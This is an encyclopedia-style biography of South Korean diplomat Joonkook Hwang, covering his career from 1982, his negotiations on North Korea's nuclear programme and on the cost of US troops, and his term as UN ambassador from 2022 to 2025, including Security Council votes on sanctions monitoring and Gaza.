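# Joonkook Hwang: South Korean diplomat and ambassador to the United Nations, 2022 to 2025

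## Education and foreign service posts, 1982 to 2022

Joonkook Hwang (황준국), born in Seoul in December 1960, is a South Korean diplomat who served as Permanent Representative, or ambassador, to the United Nations from July 2022 to July 2025. South Korea had a seat on the Security Council for the last 18 months of his term, and Hwang spoke for it there. In December 2024 he told the Council that artificial intelligence could endanger peace through misuse or by escaping human control. Before his UN posting he had spent 36 years in government service, much of it on North Korea's nuclear programme, and he was South Korea's chief envoy on that issue from 2014 to 2016.

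The Security Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security. It can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, and its decisions bind every member state. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats, and each can veto a resolution. The General Assembly, where each country has one vote, elects the other ten members, which have no veto, to two-year terms. South Korea has served three such terms, in 1996–97, 2013–14 and 2024–25 (The Korea Times, 2025). A Permanent Representative heads a country's UN mission in New York and speaks and votes there on instructions from home. "Permanent" refers to the standing mission, not to a permanent seat on the Council.

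### How the South Korean foreign service works

When Hwang joined the foreign ministry, diplomats normally entered by competitive state examination. Lee's newspaper profile from the time of Hwang's UN appointment, *Hwang Junguk, UN Ambassador, 'North Korea Nuclear Expert' and 'Yoon Support Chairman'*, places him in the 16th round. Successful candidates then moved every few years between posts in Seoul and missions abroad, rising from third secretary through second and first secretary, counsellor and minister to ambassador. Kim Hong-kyun, who followed Hwang as nuclear envoy, had a career of this kind. According to the curriculum vitae in Diplomatisches Magazin's *H.E. Hong Kyun Kim*, Kim passed the examination in May 1984 and joined the ministry that July. He went to Washington as second secretary in 1990, then served as first secretary in Senegal from 1992 and in Geneva from 1997.

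South Korea has since replaced the old examination with selection and training at the Korea National Diplomatic Academy. KEI's *Dukhwan Hwang* outlines the career of a first secretary in Washington who entered that way in 2015.

Ambassadors are a partial exception to this, because the president appoints them and may choose people from outside the ministry. When President Yoon Suk-yeol filled four major posts in June 2022, he sent Chung Jae-ho, a professor, to China and Hwang to the UN, according to BOL News' *South Korea president appoints new envoys to China, Japan, Russia, UN*. In April 2026 the London embassy went to Kim Heungjong, a former head of an economic research institute who had advised President Lee Jae-myung's party while Lee led it. Asia Economy's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Appoints Kim Heungjong, Former President of KIEP* reports that the same round sent two career diplomats,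 from the embassies in Israel and Egypt, to the Dominican Republic and Bahrain. These two rounds suggest, though on thin evidence, that outsiders tend to get the prominent posts.

Hwang was a career diplomat until 2018, but by 2022 he had been out of government for four years and had chaired a support committee for Yoon's presidential campaign.

### Education and the record of posts

Hwang graduated in economics from Seoul National University in 1982 and joined the foreign ministry the same year. He received a master's degree in public affairs from Princeton in 1986. These dates come from the biography in *The Republic of Korea and the UN Security Council*, The Korea Society's notice for a talk he gave in March 2024. That biography also has the fullest list of his senior posts. *Hwang Joon-kook*, Lim and DuMond's 2013 profile for the Washington think tank CSIS, dates several of his mid-level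 jobs in Seoul. *Welcome to Ambassador Hwang* (Morris, 2016), a note to members of the British Korean Society, adds early postings that the other biographies omit, mostly without dates. The best source for his years as ambassador in New York is the list of past heads in *About the Permanent Mission*, from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea to the UN.

| Dates | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
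| 1982 | Joins the foreign ministry | The Korea Society |
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | Embassy in London, rank not given | Morris |
| Undated | Posting to Saudi Arabia | Morris |
| 1994 | Working-level official during the US–North Korean nuclear talks in Geneva | Lee |
| 1995–97 | First Secretary, UN mission, New York | The Korea Society |
| 2000–01 | Director, Protocol Division | Lim and DuMond |
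| 2001–03 | Director, UN Division | Lim and DuMond |
| 2003–06 | Counsellor, UN mission, New York | The Korea Society |
| Undated | Official for cooperation with international organisations | Lee |
| Undated | National security work in the President's Office | Morris |
| 2008 | Assistant to the Foreign Minister | Lim and DuMond |
| 2008–10 | Ambassador and Director-General for North Korean nuclear issues | The Korea Society |
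| February 2010–2013 | Deputy Chief of Mission and Minister for Political Affairs, Washington | Lim and DuMond |
| From April 2013 | Chief negotiator with the US on sharing the cost of US troops | Lim and DuMond |
| 2014–16 | Special Representative for Korean Peninsula Peace and Security Affairs | The Korea Society |
| 2016–18 | Ambassador to the United Kingdom | The Korea Society |
| After 2018 | Visiting professor, Yonsei and Hallym universities | The Korea Society |
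| July 2022–July 2025 | Permanent Representative to the UN | Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea to the UN |

The dated posts leave gaps from 1997 to 2000 and from 2006 to 2008. The undated work in the President's Office may have been during one of them.

Some of the disagreements between the biographies are probably due to translation. Lee calls Hwang "Minister-Counselor" in Washington, while the official biography calls him the embassy's second-in-command. Lee also lists him as head of the "Korea Peace Negotiation Headquarters" from 2014. The Special Representative ran that ministry office, so both titles describe one job. The post of adviser to the foreign minister is harder to reconcile. Lim and DuMond date it to 2008, before Washington, but Lee lists "Special Advisor to the Minister" after Washington. Either Lee's list is not strictly chronological or Hwang advised two ministers.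 The sources also differ slightly on the start of his time as UN ambassador. The mission counts it from July 2022, but the United Nations' *presentation of credentials in 2022 with photos* records that he presented his credentials, the formal letter of appointment, on 2 August. New ambassadors commonly arrive days or weeks before that ceremony.

### The early postings at the UN

South Korea was still a new member of the UN when Hwang first went to New York. It had kept an observer mission there since 1951 but joined only in 1991, and in January 1996, a few months into his posting, it took its first seat on the Security Council. The biographies give only his rank for these years, so it is unclear whether he worked on Council business. His surviving statements come from the General Assembly's working group on Council reform, which was open to all member states and debated the Council's size,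 membership and veto. Global Policy Forum, an organisation that monitored the UN, kept his interventions from one week of the group's debates as *Mr. Joon Kook Hwang, Republic of Korea (May 2-8, 1997)*.

Hwang wanted the UN Charter's veto rules amended. He argued that promises of restraint by individual permanent members were not enough, and noted wide support for limiting the veto to action under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that covers sanctions and force. Under the existing rules, one permanent member could also block the appointment of a Secretary-General or the admission of a new country. Soviet vetoes had kept South Korea out of the UN in the 1940s and 1950s, though Hwang did not mention this.

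A few days later Hwang responded to a proposal by the group's officers to find the majority view on each issue in turn and assemble a reform from the results. He did not object, but he warned that the package might not have a majority behind it, since a different set of countries would make up the majority on each issue. Suppose, for example, that three states vote on three proposals, and each state finds a different one so objectionable that it would reject any package containing it. Each proposal would pass by two votes to one, but the package would get no votes. Hwang applied the point to the Council's size. Some permanent members would go no higher than 21 seats, while the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted to add at least 11 to the existing 15. He said South Korea had no number in mind because the answer depended on whether any of the new seats would be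 permanent.

South Korea opposed adding permanent seats to the UN Security Council. Hwang called them undemocratic, since their holders would never again face an election, and asked for additional elected seats only. He insisted that this was an objection of principle and not aimed at any candidate. It could have been read as aimed at Japan, which had ruled Korea as a colony until 1945 and was one of the two leading candidates, along with Germany.

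Germany had tried to meet the objection by offering a periodic review, under which new permanent members could lose their seats. Hwang noted that the German paper relied on Article 108 of the Charter, which requires the votes of two-thirds of UN members for an amendment. Removing a permanent member would therefore take a two-thirds vote, and the member could keep its seat with the support of little more than a third. With 185 members in 1997, a country seeking an ordinary elected seat needed as many as 124 votes, while a permanent member under review could have kept its seat with 62. Hwang said that such a review could become a "mere rubber stamp", and invited the Germans to correct him if he had misread their paper.

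He was equally doubtful about seats that would belong permanently to a region and rotate among its countries. He asked whether the holder would have a veto and have to use it on the region's behalf, and who would decide what 48 Asian countries jointly wanted. He said South Korea had learned on the Council that even a national position was sometimes hard to settle, and that the whole idea "gives my delegation a headache".

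Hwang was arguing for Seoul's policy. His ambassador, Park Soo Gil, told the same working group that Korea's support for expansion "in the non-permanent category remains unchanged" (*Amb. PARK Soo Gil, Permanent Representative*). It is harder to judge how much of the argument was Hwang's own, though he made at least one of his replies to Germany directly after its delegate had spoken. Korea still held this position 26 years later, when Hwang, by then ambassador himself, again opposed any new permanent seats, "with or without veto" (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Joonkook HWANG*, 2023).

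Back in Seoul, Hwang ran the Protocol Division, which handles diplomatic ceremony and official visits. In 2001 he took over the UN Division, which prepares instructions for the mission in New York. That year South Korea's foreign minister, Han Seung-soo, became president of the General Assembly. In *Ambassador's Greetings*, published by South Korea's Permanent Mission to the UN, Hwang later counted the presidency among the country's main achievements at the UN.

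He returned to the mission in 2003 as political counsellor, this time in charge of Security Council affairs, according to Lim and DuMond. South Korea had no seat on the Council in those years. A diplomat in that position learns about the Council's closed consultations from colleagues who attend them and reports home on whatever affects the country's interests. Hwang's two postings at the mission and his time in the UN Division gave him about seven years of UN work before he became ambassador.

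### From the nuclear desk to Washington and London

In 2008 Hwang became deputy head of South Korea's delegation to the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. The two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia had begun the talks in Beijing in 2003 with the aim of ending the programme. The main result was the Joint Statement of September 2005, in which North Korea agreed to give up its nuclear weapons in return for energy aid and security assurances. Taeyong Cho, another career diplomat who specialised in the subject, took part from 2004 to 2006, according to 38 North's *Taeyong Cho*. The six delegations last held a full round in December 2008, and North Korea withdrew the following year. When Hwang became head of delegation in 2014, the talks had not been held for more than five years.

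Hwang was posted to Washington in February 2010, between his two nuclear posts. He was deputy chief of mission, the diplomat who manages the embassy's staff and takes charge when the ambassador is away. As minister for political affairs, he also oversaw the embassy's dealings with the US government on the alliance and on North Korea. For part of this time his ambassador was Han Duck-soo, later prime minister under Yoon. In Hwang's first year, the South Korean warship Cheonan sank, which investigators blamed on a North Korean torpedo, and the North shelled Yeonpyeong island. His biographers record his titles in Washington but little of what he did there. He left in 2013 to lead the talks with the United States on the cost of its troops in Korea.

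Hwang's next embassy posting was as ambassador in London, where he arrived in the spring of 2016, some months after his predecessor had left to become a vice foreign minister. Morris counted him as at least the third South Korean ambassador to arrive there from the post of Special Representative. Besides handling relations with the British government, the embassy looks after Korean residents, whom it has put at 39,000, promotes Korean culture and serves as South Korea's mission to the International Maritime Organization, the London-based UN shipping agency. Britain voted to leave the European Union within months of Hwang's arrival. Its trade with South Korea ran under an EU agreement, so the two governments had to start thinking about a replacement.

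The posting ended in 2018. Lee reports that the government recalled him amid controversy over a side agreement from the troop-cost talks, while the biography in The Korea Society's notice lists only his retirement from government that year. He then became a visiting professor at Yonsei and Hallym universities, where he taught courses on Northeast Asian politics and the North Korean nuclear crisis.

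## Negotiating on North Korea's nuclear programme and the cost of US troops

Hwang first worked on the North Korean nuclear issue in 1994, when the United States and North Korea negotiated the Agreed Framework in Geneva. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and in return the United States promised fuel oil and two modern power reactors. South Korea did not take part in the talks, although it later paid most of the reactor project's cost. Lee describes Hwang as a working-level official involved in the negotiations, which for a South Korean probably meant following the talks through the Americans and preparing Seoul's positions. The deal broke down in 2002, North Korea restarted the reactor, and the Six-Party Talks began in 2003.

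### The fuel rods at Yongbyon

Hwang began negotiating on North Korea's nuclear programme in March 2008, when he became deputy chief delegate to the Six-Party Talks and head of the ministry's planning team on the issue. The delegates were then carrying out a 2007 deal in which North Korea would disable its plutonium facilities in return for a million tons of heavy fuel oil or equivalent aid. According to the Arms Control Association, the six countries had agreed on 11 disabling steps, and North Korea had completed eight by the start of 2009. It was dragging out another step by removing only 15 spent fuel rods a day from the reactor, and it threatened to slow to one a day because aid was falling behind. South Korea was holding back about 3,000 tons of steel plate. In December 2008 the talks stalled over how to verify what North Korea had declared about its past nuclear work.

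One of the unfinished steps concerned fuel rods that North Korea had never used. Fresh rods for the Yongbyon reactor contain natural uranium and no plutonium. Plutonium forms while the rods are in the reactor, and a separate plant can then extract it from the spent rods for weapons. With fresh rods, the reactor can run again and produce more. Reporters often confused fresh rods with spent ones. NK Econ Watch's *DPRK looks to sell (un)spent fuel rods* (2009) first reported that North Korea was offering its spent fuel, then corrected the story after a reader pointed out the mistake.

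North Korea had about 14,800 fresh rods, holding just over 100 tons of uranium. The reactor took about 8,000 at a time, so this was nearly two full loads by number. If South Korea bought the rods and shipped them out, North Korea would find it much harder to restart the reactor, even if it reversed the other disabling steps. Seoul had been considering this for some time. An earlier report, Daily NK's *Kim Yang Gun's Visit to South Korea*, quoted a source who called a purchase one of many options and said that South Korean power plants could use the material as fuel. That would have taken some work, because the rods were uranium metal and South Korea's plants burn uranium oxide. NK Econ Watch passed on an estimate of over $10 million, or roughly $100 per kilogram of uranium, which was small by the standards of nuclear diplomacy.

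In January 2009 Hwang took a team to inspect the rods. The Jerusalem Post reported that he would be the most senior South Korean official to visit Pyongyang since North Korea broke off reconciliation talks. Shortly before the trip, the North had said it would not reveal its whole arsenal unless inspectors also checked for nuclear weapons in South Korea. In a BBC report archived by News Sniffer, Hwang said that such comments were not new and that diplomacy would continue. Kim Yong-hyun, a professor at Dongguk University, told AFP that the invitation was a "positive signal" that the North was willing to continue disablement.

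On 16 January the six-member team saw the fuel rods in storage at Yongbyon, as AFP's *South Korean team checks North's fuel rods* (2009) reported, and returned to Pyongyang for further talks. The team took photographs, which the South Korean government released the next month. Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Fuel Rod* (2009) welcomed the photographs because specialists had been arguing about the size of the rods and how the North stored them.

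Hwang had less success with the diplomacy. After five days in the North, he told reporters that the discussions had stayed on "technical aspects" and that he "was limited in who he could meet", according to DefenceTalk's *North Korea has 100 tons of uranium*. The North Koreans did not let him visit their foreign ministry or see their chief negotiator, Kim Kye-gwan. They had asked him to concentrate on the unused rods, so he had little chance to work on the verification dispute during the trip.

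Hwang's visit had given Seoul a first-hand look at the stockpile, but no sale followed and the rods stayed in North Korea. By late February Ri Gun, a senior North Korean diplomat, was telling visiting American scholars that he saw no favourable atmosphere "in the near future to discuss the abandonment of nuclear weapons", as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *2009*. In April North Korea launched a long-range rocket, left the Six-Party Talks after the Security Council condemned the launch, and expelled the inspectors at Yongbyon. It tested a nuclear device in May.

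### Special Representative, 2014 to 2016

Hwang returned to the issue in 2014 as Special Representative, a post with the rank of vice foreign minister. He was formally the head of South Korea's delegation to the Six-Party Talks, which were not being held at the time. Instead, envoys from the five countries other than North Korea met, usually in twos or threes, to discuss their terms for resuming talks with it. In April 2014 Hwang met his American and Japanese counterparts, Glyn Davies and Junichi Ihara, in Washington, and then China's envoy, Wu Dawei, in Beijing. Later that year Sung Kim, until then the US ambassador in Seoul, replaced Davies.

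The main dispute was over preconditions for resuming formal talks. South Korea, the United States and Japan wanted North Korea to show first that it was serious about giving up its weapons, for example by halting its tests and letting inspectors back into Yongbyon. They did not want to make new concessions in return for promises the North had already made in 2005 and 2007. North Korea rejected preconditions, and China, which hosted the talks, wanted them to restart soon. In January 2015 the North offered to suspend nuclear tests if the United States called off that year's military exercises with South Korea, but the United States refused.

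In 2015 Seoul promoted a way around this, which it called exploratory talks. The parties would first meet informally, without preconditions, to find out whether North Korea was willing to negotiate about its weapons at all. North Korea could have attended without conceding anything, and the other five without committing to full negotiations. North Korea did not take up the idea.

On 6 January 2016 North Korea carried out its fourth nuclear test, and Hwang's task changed from restarting talks to organising sanctions. A week later he met Sung Kim and the new Japanese envoy, Kimihiro Ishikane, in Seoul, and then went to Beijing to see Wu. China was the country he most needed to persuade, since it had a veto on the Security Council and accounted for most of North Korea's trade. South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, proposed that the five countries meet without the North, but Beijing preferred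 to keep the six-party format. After a North Korean rocket launch in February, Seoul closed the Kaesong industrial park, where South Korean firms employed North Korean workers. In March the Council adopted Resolution 2270, which required states to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea and restricted its exports of coal and iron. Around this time Kim Hong-kyun took over as Special Representative and Hwang prepared to leave for London.

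### The agreement on the cost of US troops, 2014 to 2018

In April 2013, before he took the nuclear post, Hwang became South Korea's chief negotiator with the United States for the ninth Special Measures Agreement. These agreements are exceptions to a 1966 treaty on the status of US forces in South Korea, which requires the United States to pay for most of the forces' upkeep. The South Korean defence ministry's *2018 Defense White Paper* attributes the first agreement, in 1991, to American budget problems and South Korea's economic growth.

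The money serves three purposes. The table's terms come from the official text, the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Republic of Korea* (2014), and its amounts come from the white paper. "In kind" means South Korea pays a contractor and US forces receive a building or a service instead of money.

| Category | What South Korea pays for | Form | 2015, billion won |
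|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Wages and benefits of the US forces' Korean employees, up to 75% of the total | Cash | 349.0 |
| Construction | Military buildings for US use | In kind, except design and supervision, which average 12% of project costs | 414.8 |
| Logistics | Ammunition storage, fuel distribution, transport, repairs and similar services | In kind | 168.2 |
| Total | | | 932.0 |

Hwang was under pressure both from the Americans and at home. Lim and DuMond, writing as the talks began, estimated that South Korea was covering 40–45% of the cost of the US forces by 2012 under the previous agreement, and expected the Americans to ask for more. At home, the government was trying to buy 60 fighter jets and four surveillance drones, and it had to justify a 3.8% rise in the defence budget while the economy was weakening. The first round took place in Washington on 2 July 2013. Both governments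 hoped to finish by the end of October, two months before the previous agreement expired.

They missed both dates and settled on 11 January 2014. The talks took ten high-level rounds, compared with five or six in the past, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's announcement of the deal, *제9차 한･미 방위비 분담 협상 타결* (2014). Hwang's counterpart was Eric John of the State Department. The Americans had asked for a large increase, citing the threat from North Korea, the cost of keeping their forces ready and their own budget cuts. South Korea wanted a smaller increase and more say over how the US forces spent the money.

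They agreed on 920 billion won for 2014 (about $867 million at the time), 5.8% more than the 869.5 billion won of 2013. The first-year increase had been larger at five of the seven earlier renewals, peaking at 25.7% in 2002, but it was only 2.5% in 2009. The ministry's announcement does not include the American demand, so it is hard to tell how far Hwang persuaded the Americans to compromise.

The agreement still tied payments in later years to inflation. Each year's payment rose by South Korea's consumer price inflation rate from two years earlier, up to a limit of 4%. The 2015 payment, for example, rose by the 2013 rate of 1.3%, from 920 billion won to the 932.0 billion reported in the white paper. At the 4% limit it would have been 956.8 billion. Inflation stayed low, and by 2018 the annual payment had reached only about 960 billion won, some 4% above its 2014 level.

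The ministry presented its reforms to the spending rules as the main achievement. Under the old system, the US forces told Seoul how they had divided the money among the three categories, and handed over a list of construction projects just before work began. Under the new agreement, the two sides would review the division together, and the Americans would submit draft construction lists a year earlier, with descriptions. Other measures were meant to help small Korean contractors and the Korean workforce. The United States also agreed that Seoul could report more of the spending to South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly.

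The opposition Democratic Party called the result a bad agreement and accused the government of having "hoisted a white flag before the United States", according to Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul newspaper. The party asked why the US forces needed an increase when they still had 738 billion won unspent from earlier contributions, equal to four-fifths of a year's payment. The newspaper added that the Americans had to consult Seoul on spending but did not need its consent, and that South Korea had no means of enforcing the reforms.

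The official text largely supports this for construction. The US commander chose and ranked the projects. South Korean officials could take an objection as far as their defence minister, but he could only discuss it with the commander, and the text has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the two. South Korea had more control over logistics, because its defence ministry gave final approval to projects and contracts. The text also allowed unspent in-kind contributions to roll over to the next year, with only a promise from both sides to keep them small. Hwang had therefore won his government better information and earlier consultation, but the Americans still made the decisions on construction, the largest category in 2015.

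On 2 February 2014, Hwang attended the signing in Seoul, where Sung Kim signed for the United States, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Special Measures Agreement* (2014). The National Assembly ratified the agreement in April despite criticism from the opposition. The US defence secretary expressed his thanks, according to American Forces Press Service's *Hagel Welcomes New ROK Defense Cost-sharing Agreement* (2014).

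### The alleged side agreement and the recall from London

Four years later, in 2018, Hwang was recalled from London "amid controversy over a side agreement" from the negotiations, according to Lee. Lee does not explain what the side agreement was said to contain, who made the allegation or whether Hwang had approved such an agreement. Searches in Korean and English turned up no findings from a foreign ministry inquiry and no response from Hwang, so it remains unclear whether the allegation was true.

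Cash payments for construction were a sensitive part of the cost-sharing arrangements before and after Hwang's agreement. In 2008 South Korea negotiated a gradual move from cash to in-kind construction so that it could see where its money went. According to officials cited in *Seoul to Reduce Cash Provision to US Military* (Jung, 2008), South Korea would build 30% of the facilities itself in 2009 and all of them by 2011.

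In diplomatic notes exchanged in February 2014, the two governments agreed that South Korea could provide cash to complete a project if the in-kind procedures were not working. A more detailed arrangement followed on 18 June, two months after the National Assembly had ratified the main agreement. It allowed additional cash "in exceptional cases" where both sides agreed that military needs required the Americans to award and run the contract themselves, and where the Americans had too little cash in reserve. It ruled out using the money for golf courses, bowling alleys and other recreation. South Korea's defence ministry and the US forces signed the arrangement, and the State Department later published it with the main agreement.

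The next agreement, in 2019, removed the exception for cash. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *ROK and US Reach Agreement on 10th Special Measures Agreement* (2019) that the two governments had, "unlike in the past", reviewed and agreed on the implementing arrangement together with the main text, and that it planned to submit both to the National Assembly. That same month, a South Korean lawmaker told WOSU (2019), an American public broadcaster, that the United States had also demanded cash for secure communication rooms on its bases, on top of the formal agreement. None of these sources mentions Hwang in connection with the cash or identifies the 2014 exception as the alleged side agreement.

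The biography in The Korea Society's notice, by contrast, mentions only his retirement that year. The two accounts are compatible, since a government can recall an ambassador who then retires. Official biographies of serving ambassadors rarely mention disputes, so the omission is weak evidence that there was no dispute. Lee's account is a single sentence written four years later, and "amid controversy" does not necessarily mean that the controversy caused the recall.

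Politics may also have played a part. A conservative government had negotiated the agreement, and the Democratic Party, which had attacked it while in opposition, had been in power since May 2017. When the conservatives won back the presidency in 2022, they sent Hwang to the UN, so they did not hold the events of 2018 against him.

### Views on cost-sharing after he retired

In 2020 the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, invited Hwang to discuss the cost-sharing talks then under way. The 2019 agreement had covered only one year and had expired without a replacement. A week before the event, President Trump had rejected Seoul's latest offer. Because of the dispute, US forces had put about 4,000 of their 8,500 Korean employees on unpaid leave, Asia Economy reported, after turning down a South Korean proposal to settle the workers' wages separately. The US Department of Defense warned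 that infrastructure projects would remain suspended and that its forces' longer-term readiness was at risk.

Hwang took questions from congressional staff and from the moderator, Clint Work. The centre's summary lists his subjects but gives little of his reasoning. He said the Trump administration's approach differed notably from those of earlier administrations, and discussed other ways of negotiating and how a long stalemate would affect readiness. He also discussed the growing influence of South Korean domestic politics on the alliance, and called for greater and more skilled management of it. Hwang had experienced those politics directly, through the opposition's attack on his agreement and, if Lee's account is right, the way his London posting ended.

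The two governments settled in March 2021, after Trump had left office. South Korea agreed to pay 1.18 trillion won for that year, an increase of 13.9%. The Korea Times' *Korea to pay 13.9% more to host US troops* (2021) reported that the annual payment would now follow South Korea's defence budget instead of consumer prices. Under this arrangement, the payment grew by about 19% in the four years to 2025, compared with 4% in the four years after the first year of Hwang's agreement. Low inflation explains part of that gap. For 2026 to 2030, the two countries returned to an inflation link like the one in Hwang's agreement, with increases limited to 5% a year, according to Asia Economy's *2026 South Korea-US Military Defense Cost Sharing Agreement*.

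## Ambassador to the United Nations, 2022 to 2025

In July 2021 Hwang, who had been out of government for three years, became chairman of the support committee responsible for collecting donations for Yoon Suk-yeol's presidential campaign. Yoon himself proposed Hwang, who "readily accepted", according to Oh in *Hwang Jun-guk, Former Ambassador to the UK*. Yoon won the election in March 2022 and named Hwang Permanent Representative that June, according to *Yoon names ambassadors to Japan, China, Russia, UN* in The Korea Times.

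It is unclear how much Hwang's campaign work contributed to his appointment. His experience at the UN and on North Korea would have made him a plausible choice for any conservative president. But he had been retired for four years, and Yoon could have promoted a serving diplomat.

### North Korean human rights as a security matter

Hwang took up North Korean human rights within weeks of arriving. Every year, UN bodies adopt a resolution condemning North Korea's abuses. South Korea had not co-sponsored it since 2019, because the previous, liberal government was trying to restart dialogue with the North. In September 2022 Hwang told the Yonhap news agency that Seoul had been "clearly passive" and that "this has to return to normal", according to The Korea Times' *UN ambassador stresses need for S. Korea to co-sponsor resolution*.

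By November 2023 South Korea was co-sponsoring the General Assembly's resolution and had helped to draft it. In an interview for The Asia Business Daily's *UN Ambassador on Security Council Membership*, Hwang drew attention to the resolution's new reference to the Convention against Torture. China sends back North Koreans who cross its border, arguing that they are not refugees and so have no right to refugees' protection from return. The torture convention, which China has joined, forbids sending anyone to a country where they risk torture. The resolution could not compel China to stop, but it gave China's critics a legal argument that did not depend on refugee status.

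Hwang also wanted the Security Council to discuss North Korea's treatment of its own people. Because the Council deals with peace and security, he had to explain how that treatment threatened other countries, and he argued mainly that it helped fund the North's missiles. In August 2023 he told reporters that North Korea had tested 12 intercontinental missiles in a year and a half, and asked, "Where do you think the funds for this came from?" He pointed to forced labour in prison camps, the earnings of tens of thousands of workers sent abroad, and spending withheld from vulnerable people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hwang Jun-guk, UN Ambassador*.

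Good evidence supports at least part of this. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, later told the Council that his office had interviewed many of the workers sent abroad, and that the state took up to 90% of their wages. In a 2017 resolution on North Korea's weapons, the Council had ordered countries to send such workers home.

China argues that human rights belong in other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council in Geneva, and that raising them in the Security Council makes it harder to ease tensions and negotiate over nuclear weapons. Russia and some elected members have taken a similar view, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Open Briefing on the Human Rights Situation* (2024). Hwang conceded that a Council meeting was unlikely to produce results, but said that publicity and wider condemnation were "almost the only way" to improve matters under the circumstances.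 His argument supports meeting in a prominent forum but does not address China's concern about negotiations. That concern was weaker in 2023, when there were no nuclear negotiations to disrupt.

On 17 August 2023, the Council held its first open briefing on the subject since 2017. Albania, Japan and the United States requested the meeting, and South Korea, which was not then a Council member, supported the request.

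### Election to the Council

South Korea had by then won a seat on the Security Council. On 6 June 2023, 180 of the 192 countries voting in the General Assembly supported it, and it needed 128. UNifeed's *UN / SECURITY COUNCIL MEMBERS ELECTION* (2023) reports 188 votes for Sierra Leone and 184 for Algeria, the other candidates for the African and Asia-Pacific seats. There were only three candidates for these three seats, so the vote was less of a test than the one for the Eastern European seat, where Slovenia beat Belarus by 153 to 38.

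Speaking after the vote, Hwang listed four priorities: peacekeeping and peacebuilding; women, peace and security (the UN's programme on women's part in preventing and ending conflicts); cybersecurity; and climate security. He added that South Korea was "ready to deal with" other matters, including North Korea. In November he told South Korean correspondents in New York that North Korea's nuclear weapons and human rights were the "primary focus", followed by the four campaign pledges. The first list was meant for the countries that had just voted, many of which had little interest in Korea. The November list, meant for readers at home, was a better guide to the next 18 months.

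Elected members of the Security Council have no veto, but a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, so the five permanent members need at least four elected members to pass one. Any seven members can defeat a resolution by withholding support. Elected members can also call for meetings, speak at them, and propose resolutions or changes to other countries' drafts. They chair most of the committees that oversee sanctions, and each holds the Council presidency for a month at least once in its term. South Korea had been sitting in on all meetings, including closed ones, since October 2023, as incoming members do.

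### North Korean missiles and the Panel of Experts

The first major North Korean issue of the term came up at a meeting on Ukraine on 10 January 2024, when Hwang condemned Russia for firing North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine. The United States said Russia had done so on three days since 30 December. Council resolutions that Russia had supported ban all arms trade with North Korea. Hwang argued that the launches also endangered South Korea, because they gave the North data on how its missiles performed in a war. According to The Asia Business Daily's *UN Ambassador*, he said one missile had flown 460 kilometres, about the distance from Wonsan in North Korea to Busan on South Korea's southern coast. He also warned that the North might now sell missiles to other countries to pay for its weapons programme. He called on Russia to withdraw from Ukraine and promised continued South Korean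 aid.

Russia could veto any response by the Council, and in March it used its veto to end the Panel of Experts. The Panel investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea and reported to the Council, which had renewed the Panel's mandate without opposition for 14 years. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the month of negotiation before the vote. The United States, which drafts the Council's texts on North Korea, circulated a first version of the resolution on 26 February. China wanted the Panel to report less often and to have its reports endorsed by a committee of Council members. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to lapse each year unless the Council renewed them, which would have allowed any permanent member to end them with a veto.

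South Korea tried to strengthen the text by proposing a sentence saying that the Panel had the authority to report on individual missile launches, because some of the Panel's members doubted that it did. The Americans softened this to encouragement and then, after China and Russia objected, to a request that the Panel keep the committee "informed" of breaches. The final draft also made the Panel's midterm report confidential and promised a review of the sanctions by April 2025.

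Despite these concessions, Russia vetoed the draft on 28 March. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia's delegate said that the Panel had become biased and that the sanctions hurt ordinary North Koreans without achieving their aims, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The American delegate attributed the veto to the Panel having begun, over the past year, to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". South Korea's foreign ministry said in its *MOFA Spokesperson's Statement on UN Security Council’s Failure to Adopt Draft Resolution* (2024) that the government "deeply regrets" the outcome.

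The Panel closed at the end of April, though the sanctions remained in force. In October 2024 South Korea, the United States, Japan and eight other countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Governments arranged this from their capitals, and Kim Hong-kyun, Hwang's successor as nuclear envoy and by then a vice foreign minister, announced it in Seoul with American and Japanese officials. Russia cannot veto the team's mandate or block its reports. But Moscow and Beijing can more easily dismiss its findings, because the team consists entirely of like-minded countries, while the old Panel had Chinese and Russian members and reported on the Council's behalf. The team published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia.

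### The war in Gaza

On 25 March 2024, three days before Russia's veto, the Council adopted Resolution 2728, a joint draft by its ten elected members that demanded an immediate ceasefire in Gaza for the month of Ramadan. Fourteen members, including South Korea, voted for it, and the United States abstained. The elected members could not enforce the resolution, however. The United States called it non-binding, and the fighting went on. Russia's delegate brought this up in the debate on the Panel of Experts, saying that a country that treated Council decisions this way had no right to lecture others.

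The elected members proposed further drafts in November 2024 and June 2025. Each received 14 votes, but the United States vetoed both. South Korea thus opposed the United States, its main ally, on Gaza while working closely with it on North Korea. Sponsoring the drafts with nine other members carried less diplomatic risk than acting alone would have.

### The Council presidency of June 2024

South Korea held the Council presidency in June 2024, for the first time in a decade. The president chairs meetings and draws up the month's programme, but has to consult the other members and cannot overrule them. Hwang presented the programme to reporters on 3 June. He expected objections to a planned meeting on North Korean human rights. *UN Security Council to discuss North Korea human rights* (Besheer, 2024) quotes him as saying of the countries opposed to it, "We know their logic". He answered that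 the human rights situation in North Korea, unlike that in other countries, was already on the Council's formal agenda. South Korea had helped to put it there in December 2014, during its previous term, as one of ten members that requested the first meeting on the subject.

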